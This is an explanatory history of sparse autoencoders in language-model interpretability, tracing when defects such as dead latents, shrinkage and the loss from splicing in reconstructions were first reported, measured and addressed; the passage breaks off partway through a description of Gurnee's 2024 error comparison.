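# When the defects of sparse autoencoders were first reported, and when the field adopted them

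## Sparse autoencoders and what counts as a first report

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its components. The method became popular in 2023 and remained a leading one until 2025. Over the same period, researchers described five defects in it, some of them in the papers that popularized it. Whether the field had fair warning before it invested heavily therefore depends on dates that are sometimes only weeks apart, and on what the first version of each document contained.

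### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes for each token a vector of numbers called the activation. In MLP layers, each number is the output of a single neuron, so an obvious way to study the model is to examine what each neuron responds to.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model has detected from the fact that one is active.

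One likely cause is superposition. A model can use far more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script") than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, a particular combination of many neurons, instead of giving each feature its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Any further directions must overlap with those, and overlapping features interfere. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a model can still benefit from this arrangement, but only if the features are sparse, each active on only a small share of tokens, so that few of them interfere at any one time.

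*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a June 2023 walk-through of the earliest work on the method, gives the smallest case. Three features fit into two dimensions if only one is active at a time. Each feature is then a ray from the origin. The ray an activation lies on identifies the feature, and the activation's distance from the origin gives the feature's strength. If several features can be active at once, their strengths cannot be uniquely recovered, because there are three unknowns and only two numbers.

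The Anthropic team tried to train models without superposition, but neurons were still polysemantic even in models where only one neuron is active at a time. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a toy model that has a single neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The remaining option was to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations after training.

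### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, which is usually wider than the activation it takes in. Each hidden unit is a latent, and the hope is that each latent will match one feature of the model. (Papers of 2022 and 2023 often call latents "neurons" or "features", which makes them easy to misread now.) In the Anthropic version an encoder turns the activation x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximate copy of x, the reconstruction x̂:

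f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here W and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned vectors of constants, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction is thus a weighted sum of dictionary directions, plus the constant c. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the following loss, averaged over millions of activations:

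L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent activations and pushes most of them to zero; λ sets its strength. The dictionary directions all have length one. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the network could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latent activations smaller.

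In a small example with two dimensions and three latents, the dictionary directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and b and c are zero. The activation to rebuild is x = (−3, 4.5). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets −3, 5.4 and −1.8. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (0, 5.4, 0) and only the second latent is active. The decoder returns 5.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3.24, 4.32), which is close to x, with a squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

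Adding 0.375 of the first direction to 5.625 of the second reconstructs the activation exactly, but two latents are then active and the penalty applies to a sum of 6 instead of 5.4. Which solution has the lower loss depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the exact solution has a loss of 0.60 and the one-latent solution 0.63. At λ = 0.2, the losses are 1.20 and 1.17, so the autoencoder achieves a lower loss by leaving part of the activation out. Every activation involves this trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and no value of λ is plainly the right one. When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, they found a smooth trade-off curve with no kink, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

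Researchers measure a trained autoencoder's sparsity by its L0, the average number of latents active on a token. To find out what a latent stands for, they collect the texts that activate it most strongly, or they change the model's activation along the latent's direction and see how the output changes. One latent in the Anthropic paper responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. The neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

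Later designs changed parts of this recipe but kept its general form. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the L1 penalty and fixed the number of active latents directly. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines a sparse autoencoder by an encoder, a decoder, a reconstruction loss and a sparsity constraint.

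### The three founding documents

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, published the first of them, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on a web forum in December 2022 as an interim research report. They began with artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features and mixed about five of them into each data point, making some features more common than others and some pairs more likely to occur together. Because they knew the true features, they could score a dictionary by finding the learned direction closest to each one and averaging the similarities. They then applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model with six layers.

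Cunningham and colleagues followed in September 2023 with a study of two public models, Pythia-70M (six layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers). They worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The encoder and decoder of their autoencoders shared one set of weights. Since nobody knows the true features of a real language model, they had to score latents indirectly. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from sample texts, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

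Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. The paper studied a much smaller model, a one-layer transformer, but trained its autoencoders on far more data and used separate weights for the encoder and decoder. The researchers had tried several classic methods of dictionary learning, the older mathematical problem of rebuilding data from a few elements of a large set. They chose sparse autoencoders partly because these scale to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might recover features the model cannot access.

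| Document | Model | Numbers in one activation | Latents | Activations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture interim report, December 2022 | Artificial data; six-layer model with 31 million parameters | 256 | Many sizes | About 15 million |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 15 September 2023 | Pythia-70M; Pythia-410M | 512; 1,024 | From half to eight times the length of the activation | 10 to 50 million |
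| Bricken and colleagues, 4 October 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion |

*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, written by a co-author of the September paper, says that the teams behind both 2023 papers followed the lead of the Conjecture report, though he was unsure how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The Anthropic paper describes its approach as similar to Sharkey's.

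The teams also had no direct test of success outside artificial data. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work but found nothing satisfactory, so they combined reading latents by hand, counting how often latents fired, checking the reconstruction error and testing on toy models. This affects the history of every defect, because without an agreed idea of what a good autoencoder looks like, it was hard to tell whether an odd result was a fault in the method, a fault in the training run or a fact about the language model.

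### The five defects

- A dead latent never activates over a large sample of data, so it takes up room in the dictionary and contributes nothing.
- When researchers splice reconstructions into a running model in place of its real activations, the model predicts text less well.
- Some of each activation remains unexplained even by large dictionaries, and researchers have called this remainder dark matter.
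- In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a single latent as the dictionary grows.
- In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

### Four dates for each defect

The first report of a defect is the earliest public document that describes it, under any name and anywhere in the document. Forum posts and slides count because much of the early work appeared in them. The defect may not have been named until much later, so a search for the name will miss earlier reports. The first measurement is dated separately, because giving the percentage of latents that never fire is a stronger warning than saying that some never do.

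The last of the four dates is when researchers began to treat the phenomenon as a limit on what the method can deliver, rather than as a curiosity or a tuning problem. Choosing this date takes judgement. In the Conjecture report, for instance, the plots for the language model looked quite unlike those for the artificial data. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison in early 2023 on a much smaller model, and the two sets of plots were more alike. According to *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, they suspected that the earlier autoencoders had been severely undertrained. The mismatch was public from December 2022, but the researchers who found it read it as a training problem, so it would be wrong to count it as a warning about the method from that date.

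Citations are a poor guide to any of these dates. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) list the Conjecture report under 2023, while *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists it under 2022. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues appeared again at a conference the following year with its authors in a different order, so Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) is the same work.

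Revisions make a first report harder to date than citations do. The preprint of Cunningham and colleagues went through three versions, dated 15 September, 19 September and 4 October 2023, and readers today find the last one. It includes an early measurement of how much splicing in reconstructions worsens a model's predictions. Replacing the residual stream activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40 on the Pile, a public collection of text. The last version has the same date as *Towards Monosemanticity*. If the measurement had first appeared in that version, neither team could claim to have published one before the other.

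There was good reason to suspect a late addition, because the paper changed a great deal in those three weeks. The first version has a section on erasing concepts such as gender from a model, and its abstract mentions the result; both are gone from the last version. The last version adds a discussion of related work. A reader had complained that this was missing in a comment on the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, and a co-author promised to add more background. The stated amount of training data also changed, from 10–50 million activations to 5–50 million.

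The first version already gives the rise from 25 to 40 in its paragraph on limitations, but doesn't specify the model or the text. The measurement therefore dates from 15 September 2023, nineteen days before Anthropic's paper. The details another team would need to repeat it were public by 4 October.

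## Dead latents

A sparse autoencoder can only use latents that fire. Some latents stop firing early in training and never start again, because gradient descent cannot reactivate them.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For latent i, let aᵢ be the number that the encoder computes before ReLU, dᵢ the latent's dictionary direction, and r = x − x̂ the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. When aᵢ is positive, the latent is active and the loss changes with aᵢ at the rate

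∂L/∂aᵢ = λ − 2 r·dᵢ

When a latent's ReLU input aᵢ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change in aᵢ doesn't change that output, so the latent's encoder weights get no gradient. Its dictionary direction gets none either, because the decoder multiplies that direction by the latent's activation, which is zero.

This does no harm on a single token, since a sparse latent is off on nearly all of them. But a latent that is off on every token gets no gradient at all. In the worked example of the previous section, the encoder gave the first latent a value of −3, so it stayed off. A small positive value would have made the reconstruction exact, but the gradient for that activation does not reflect this.

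The same formula shows how latents get into this state. Training strengthens an active latent only if r·dᵢ is greater than λ/2, meaning its direction matches the error closely enough to outweigh the penalty. Otherwise each update lowers aᵢ. If a latent starts with a random direction in 512 dimensions, its overlap with an error of length 1 is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044, in size and is negative as often as positive. At λ = 0.1 the overlap must exceed 0.05, so most latents that start this way get weaker when they fire. A stronger penalty raises this threshold.

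A larger dictionary makes the problem worse because more latents share the same error. Once one latent accounts for a feature, near-copies of that latent have little error left to reduce. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* predicted that all but the most accurate copy would probably die.

### The first reports

That document, from December 2022, is also the first report of dead latents in this line of work. It described them as a classic problem with ReLU, so dead units in general were already known. Unused elements were probably also a problem in earlier sparse coding, since K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, and the k-sparse autoencoders of 2013 both need a way to keep rarely chosen elements in use.

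Conjecture found almost no dead latents on artificial data as long as the dictionary had no more latents than there were true features. Dead latents appeared when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The largest dictionary with the strongest penalty that still had no dead latents was within the range of settings that best recovered the true features. The researchers therefore treated dead latents as useful. Nobody knows the number of features in a real model, but the first dead latents might show when the dictionary was big enough.

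No latents died on the small language model, even in the largest dictionaries. One possible explanation was that the model had more features than any of the dictionaries had latents, which led to a very tentative estimate of over 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. In a later comment on the report, one of its authors regretted giving the number and called it a mistake to have divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows. That mistake and the suspected undertraining would both tend to keep latents alive, so the absence of dead latents is poor evidence that language models were free of the problem.

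The first report on a language model came nine months later, in an appendix to the first version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, dated 15 September 2023. When they turned from the residual stream to MLP layers, they found many latents that never activated across the corpus. In some cases the remaining latents were no longer overcomplete, meaning they no longer had more directions than the activation has dimensions. For example, they wrote, in a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer has neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough for automatic interpretation. The early layers were an exception.

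This defeated the purpose of a wide dictionary. The researchers kept more latents alive by giving the encoder and decoder separate weights, and said they were working on a fuller solution. "Fewer than half" is rough, and it groups latents that fire too rarely to interpret with those that never fire, but it is the earliest indication in these papers of how large the problem could be on a language model.

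### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues published a remedy on 4 October 2023. Their procedure, which they called neuron resampling, gives dead latents a new start on the inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs worst:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random set of 819,200 activations.
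3. Give each of these activations a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is thus nine times as likely to be chosen.
4. For each dead latent, draw one activation with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's new dictionary direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length for living latents, and set its encoder bias to zero.
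6. Clear the optimizer's stored values for all the weights and biases that have changed. (The optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, which no longer apply to the new weights.)

The small encoder weights make the new latent fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs like the one that seeded it, so it disturbs the rest of the network as little as possible. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that looked interpretable. It worked better than doing nothing or restarting dead latents with random weights. It also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged if the researchers resampled too often.

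The paper listed several conditions that affected how many latents died: too high a learning rate, too small a batch, repetitive data, too many training steps and the choice of optimizer. These are all settings of the training run, and the paper's appendix of training advice presented dead latents as something for practitioners to manage.

### Latents that are almost dead

The same paper described a less obvious form of the problem. The researchers measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. In many autoencoders, the latents fell into two groups. In one example, the first centred on a density of about 10⁻⁵ and the second on about 10⁻⁷, or once in ten million tokens. The researchers named the second group the ultralow density cluster. Almost none of its latents were interpretable, whereas almost all of those in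 the first group were.

A count of dead latents can miss this cluster entirely. The resampling rule covers the previous 12,500 steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would fire about ten times in that window and count as alive. If such latents fired at random, about 37% would count as dead under a rule that requires ten million tokens without firing, and about 82% under a rule that requires two million. The share of dead latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the sample.

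Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, ran into this when he replicated the work on another one-layer model. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, he reported no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder weights of these rare latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, while their dictionary directions did not. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Nanda could not interpret the shared direction. He then trained an autoencoder that had to avoid that direction, and a new cluster formed around a different one.

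Initially, the Anthropic team thought the cluster was an artefact of training the autoencoder, but Nanda found the same direction when he trained with different random seeds, which suggested to him that it reflected something real in the language model.

In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for both observations. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons of the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The encoder subtracts the constant c from every activation, so its input from these neurons is nearly the same on every token. A weight of the opposite sign to that input adds a nearly constant negative amount, which has the same effect as lowering the bias. Each time a latent without a useful dictionary direction fires, training pushes its activation down, and building up these weights is one way to lower it. The direction is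 the same across seeds because it depends on the language model's weakly active neurons, but the latents that share it are failures of training.

On this account, the cluster is an earlier stage of the dead latent problem, in which the L1 penalty suppresses latents before they come to represent anything. The team confirmed some implications of the account on larger models. By February 2024, the problem was no longer confined to an appendix, and the team had described the cluster as a barrier to scaling because these latents took up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders.

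### Ghost grads and their withdrawal

The January 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, reported that the share of dead latents grew with the size of the autoencoder and could easily exceed 50% in very large ones, even with resampling. It introduced a replacement for resampling called ghost grads, which creates an artificial gradient for latents that have none.

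The method runs the autoencoder a second time on each activation, using only the latents that have not fired for two million tokens. This second pass replaces ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and increasing, so even a latent with a very negative aᵢ produces some output and gets some gradient. The method scales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the reconstruction error r and measures how far the result is from r. It then rescales this new error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss. Training therefore moves the dead latents towards the part of the activation that the other latents do not reconstruct. Because the scaled output is shorter than r, the gradient also tends to raise the dead latents' activations until they fire in the ordinary pass.

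Ghost grads left very few dead latents, and often none. They roughly doubled the computation, but the team argued that training a larger autoencoder in which half the latents die could take even more.

In February, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the artificial gradient from ghost grads reached all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team still saw a big improvement from ghost grads on one-layer models, but little difference in initial experiments on larger models, and it said it did not understand well when or why the method helped. In March, Anthropic reported that after bug fixes and other changes, it no longer saw meaningful improvements from several of its earlier interventions. It added notes to the January and February posts saying that its views on ghost grads had changed.

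By April 2024, Anthropic used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. The new setup initialized each latent's encoder weights to point in its dictionary direction. It also raised the L1 penalty from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training, which would give latents time to find a useful direction before the penalty could stop them from activating. The team had not tested each change separately, so the notes do not establish which of them kept the latents alive.

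### Dead shares in the largest autoencoders

The April note reported that the setup worked without issues up to single-digit millions of latents, across various model sizes. A month later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same setup to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, and reported far more dead latents: about 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

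In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that up to 90% of latents were dead without any remedy, and that 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which used two remedies.

| Source | Language model | Latents | Remedy | Dead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2024 | Not stated | "Very large" | Resampling | Can exceed 50% |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Various | Various | Revised training setup | Under 1% |
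| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | Revised training setup | About 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | Revised training setup | About 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | Revised training setup | About 65% |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | Matched starting directions and auxiliary loss | 7% |

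In all the figures from April onwards, a latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired for ten million tokens, so the figures are roughly comparable. In the largest Claude autoencoder, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. If all 34 million had fired equally often, each would have fired about once in 112,000 tokens, or some 90 times in ten million. Latents that never fired in ten million tokens were well below this average.

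Much of the added capacity was wasted. Going from four million latents to 34 million made the dictionary eight times larger, but the number of living latents grew only a little over fourfold, from about 2.7 million to 11.7 million. OpenAI's autoencoder had half as many latents in total but about 15 million living ones. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents, and OpenAI's result a few weeks later supports this, though it came from a different language model.

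### TopK and the auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents by replacing ReLU with TopK, an activation function they took from the 2013 work on k-sparse autoencoders. For each activation, TopK keeps the encoder's k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the training loss needs no L1 penalty.

Latents can die even without the L1 penalty, which Anthropic's account of February 2024 gave as the cause. The figure of up to 90% comes from TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, with two million latents and k = 32. A latent outside the top 32 gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, just as a latent below zero gets none with ReLU, so one that never reaches the top 32 has no direct way to improve. Like the L1 penalty, any rule that trains only the latents already in use can kill latents.

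Two other changes did the most to reduce dead latents. The first, which Anthropic had arrived at independently, was to start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction. A latent then fires on activations that already point in that direction, so its output is more likely to improve the reconstruction. If the two directions start out unrelated, whether a latent fires has no bearing on whether its output will help.

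The second was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost grads. The autoencoder reconstructs the error left by its main reconstruction, using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest encoder values. AuxK multiplies the squared error of this second reconstruction by a small coefficient (typically 1/32) and adds it to the main loss. This gives dead latents a gradient towards the unexplained part of the activation. AuxK increases computation by about 10%, whereas ghost grads had roughly doubled it.

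With either or both of these changes, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The 90% figure comes from GPT-2 small and the 7% figure from GPT-4, so the drop is not a controlled comparison. The tests on GPT-2 small are better evidence that the remedies work, and the GPT-4 result is evidence that they still work at 16 million latents. TopK was not essential to reducing dead latents, since the ReLU autoencoders that the team trained for comparison, with resampling or a gradually rising penalty, generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

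### The remedies in 2025

The problem still shaped how researchers trained autoencoders the following year. The January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a setup in which a latent fires only when its value exceeds a learned threshold. An extra loss term slightly penalizes latents that don't fire, which gives each of them a gradient. The team found this extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. It also initialized the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fired on each activation, far more than in a finished autoencoder, and then raised the sparsity penalty slowly throughout training.

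The note does not give the share of latents that were dead in this setup, so it is better evidence that the problem still needed attention than of how much of it remained. By then researchers could keep most latents alive in autoencoders with millions of them if they built a remedy into training. However, live latents may not be interpretable, and an autoencoder with a low share of dead latents may still have a large group that fire just often enough not to be counted as dead.

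## Model loss when reconstructions replace activations

An autoencoder whose latents are all alive can still reconstruct activations badly. The squared error in its training loss measures how far each reconstruction is from the activation, but not how much the difference affects the language model's predictions. To measure that effect, researchers run the model up to the layer they are studying, replace each token's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They call this splicing in. Nothing else changes, so any rise in the model's loss comes from what the reconstructions omit or distort.

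### Loss recovered

The loss is cross-entropy, measured in nats. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a large sample of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats increases perplexity by about 10.5%.

A rise in nats is hard to judge without a scale, and many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the standard definition:

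loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the intact model, L_splice is the loss with reconstructions spliced in, and L_zero is the loss with every activation at that layer set to zero. A score of 1 means that splicing does not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros. The score can also be negative, when the reconstruction is worse than zeros.

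L_zero can be so large that a poor reconstruction still scores well. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 for the spliced model and 13 for the model with zeros. The autoencoder then recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, even though the model's perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 20.1 and the typical probability it gives to the correct token has dropped from 13.5% to 5%. If zeros had raised the loss only to 5, the same spliced model would score 67%.

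L_zero also depends on where in the model the autoencoder sits. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, so setting it to zero removes all information about the text, and the model can do little better than guess. Zeroing the output of one MLP layer raises the loss less, because the rest of the residual stream bypasses that layer. A score of 95% on the residual stream can therefore mean a much larger rise in loss than 95% on an MLP layer. Converting the percentage back into nats requires L_clean and L_zero, which not all papers report.

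### The measurements of September and October 2023

The rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 that Cunningham and colleagues reported on 15 September 2023 equals a rise in loss of ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats. They did not convert it into loss recovered, which could have made the result look very different. Pythia-70M chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of about 10.8 nats. With that as L_zero, loss recovered would have been roughly 94%.

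The researchers took the figure as confirmation that their latents had not fully captured the model's internal representations, and they planned to try other architectures and another training objective. The first report of this defect already treated it as a shortcoming of the method, though only in a couple of sentences near the end of the paper.

Bricken and colleagues reported the percentage of loss recovered. Their main autoencoder, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides in their one-layer model. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents and a low L1 penalty recovered 94.5%. They advised readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail of features, so that each further gain in loss recovered would require more latents than the last. They also doubted that all their latents were cleanly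 interpretable. If some were not, part of the recovered loss would remain unexplained.

The appendix on choosing training settings gave a stronger caveat. The team considered the percentage an overestimate because a model without its MLP layer may be an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, it had also trained a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer and reached similarly high percentages. A high percentage therefore shows only that the reconstruction preserves about as much useful information as a much smaller layer could supply, not that it preserves most of what the original layer does. Anthropic published no data from these experiments.

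### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty causes some of the damage by making latents systematically underestimate the strength of features, an error called shrinkage. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent and must reproduce the number 2, with a loss of (x − 2)² + x. The exact answer, x = 2, gives a loss of 2, but training settles on x = 1.5, where the derivative, 2(x − 2) + 1, is zero and the loss is only 1.75. In general, if a feature's true strength is s and the penalty has weight λ, the latent's best value is s − λ/2, or zero if the feature is weaker than λ/2.

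The example comes from a forum reply to Lee Sharkey in the thread under Conjecture's report. In a retrospective comment, Sharkey regretted his team's handling of the L1 penalty and wrote that he expected it to make autoencoders "systematically undershoot" the right values. He added that people had already observed this in private correspondence. The person who replied had until then thought that an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction.

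Sharkey's comment cites Anthropic's paper of 4 October 2023 and describes a solution as work in progress, so he probably wrote it before 16 February 2024, when he and Benjamin Wright published a full account of the effect, which they called "feature suppression". Statisticians had known about the effect for much longer. The lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty, has "shrinkage" in its full name, and a 2009 paper had proposed refitting the regression without the penalty after the lasso has selected its variables. Anyone familiar with the lasso could have predicted shrinkage from the loss function that Conjecture published in December 2022.

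Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured feature suppression on Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the six layers and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. On average, reconstructions were between 84% and 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers and over 99% as long in the last. Their loss function divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, d, which changes the predicted shortfall to λd/2. With their settings of λ = 0.002 and d = 512, each latent should fall short by about 0.51, regardless of its strength.

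Their remedy resembled the one for the lasso. They gave each latent in a trained autoencoder an adjustable scaling factor and continued training without the penalty. They had to freeze the encoder during this stage because every variant that retrained any part of it made far more latents active. Each latent therefore still fires on the same tokens as before, but more strongly.

Adjusting the scaling factors alone closed 16% of the perplexity gap between the spliced and intact models. Retraining the dictionary directions as well raised this to 24%. In the first layer, for instance, doing both lowered perplexity from 94 to 79. The shrinkage that this method can correct therefore accounts for only a minority of the damage.

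The formula gives the same shortfall for rare and common features, but latents that fired often needed more upward correction than rare ones (the correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.79). Wright and Sharkey thought that rare latents might also be affected by regression dilution. If interference from other features adds noise to a latent's input, the best linear estimate of its strength is too low even without a penalty. Their method did not correct this error because it arises in the encoder, which they left unchanged.

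### Gated sparse autoencoders

On 25 April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) proposed a design that avoids shrinkage during training, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An ordinary encoder uses one number both to decide whether a latent fires and to set how strongly it fires, so a penalty that discourages firing also weakens the latents that do fire. The gated design computes two numbers for each latent:

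gate = W₁(x − c) + b₁

magnitude = ReLU(W₂(x − c) + b₂)

If the gate is positive, the latent's activation equals the magnitude; otherwise it is zero. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate. In the example with the number 2, the penalty can shrink the gate to 1.5, but the latent still fires because 1.5 is positive. Nothing penalises the magnitude, so it can reach 2.

An on/off decision has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error cannot train the gate directly. The researchers added an auxiliary loss that requires the gate values alone to give a reasonable reconstruction. To limit extra weights, they made each latent's row of W₂ a rescaled copy of its row in W₁. Training took about 50% more computation than for an ordinary autoencoder of the same width.

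"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports tests of gated autoencoders on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. The gated autoencoders eliminated shrinkage over the usual range of settings and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Their latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary autoencoders. The TopK autoencoders that OpenAI described in June don't use an L1 penalty, which also removes this cause of shrinkage.

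### The exchange over GPT-2 small

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and described their reconstruction scores as "pretty good". The intact model had a loss of about 3.3, and the loss stayed below 3.6 when any one autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations.

A commenter on the forum post objected that 0.3 nats was a lot. On the Pile, that is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which has almost seven times as many parameters. The figure also came from splicing in one autoencoder at a time. A researcher who wants to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another has to splice in several at once, and their errors could add up or compound.

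Bloom thought the comparison was probably about right, though not exact. The Pythia losses were measured on different text with a different tokenizer, and there was no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. He had not tried splicing in more than one autoencoder. He agreed to qualify his claim to say that the scores were good compared with those of his earlier autoencoders.

Another participant in the discussion argued that the loss matters only if the goal is to explain everything the model does. Someone who wants to explain a narrow task, monitor a model or steer its behaviour may not need a spliced model that performs as well as the original.

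The critic replied that accuracy on a narrow task proves little. In the extreme case of a single token whose activation never changes, one latent equal to that activation reconstructs it perfectly but explains nothing. A model has a limited number of parameters, so it probably handles many tasks with the same general mechanisms. An autoencoder that works on selected tasks but fails over the whole range of text may not have found those mechanisms, and explanations based on it might not hold for new inputs. The other side doubted that models work this way, because a language model's abilities might come from a huge number of crude rules of thumb. Neither side could show which view was right, but the exchange produced an easily understood comparison for the loss, five months after it was first measured.

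### Errors that do more damage than random ones

A month later, on 29 March 2024, Wes Gurnee published *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. Any reconstruction that differs from the original will do some damage, so he compared the damage from autoencoders with the damage from random errors of the same size.

Gurnee used Bloom's autoencoders, whose dictionaries have 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and ran GPT-2 small on two million tokens in sequences of 128. To measure damage, he used the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions P and the altered model's predictions Q:

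KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t that could come next, and it is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. Gurnee preferred it to loss recovered, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. A spliced model could match the original model's probability for that token and get all the other probabilities wrong, and its loss recovered would still be perfect.

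At each layer in turn, he replaced the activation x with one of the following:

- the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂;
- a random vector at the same distance from x as x̂;
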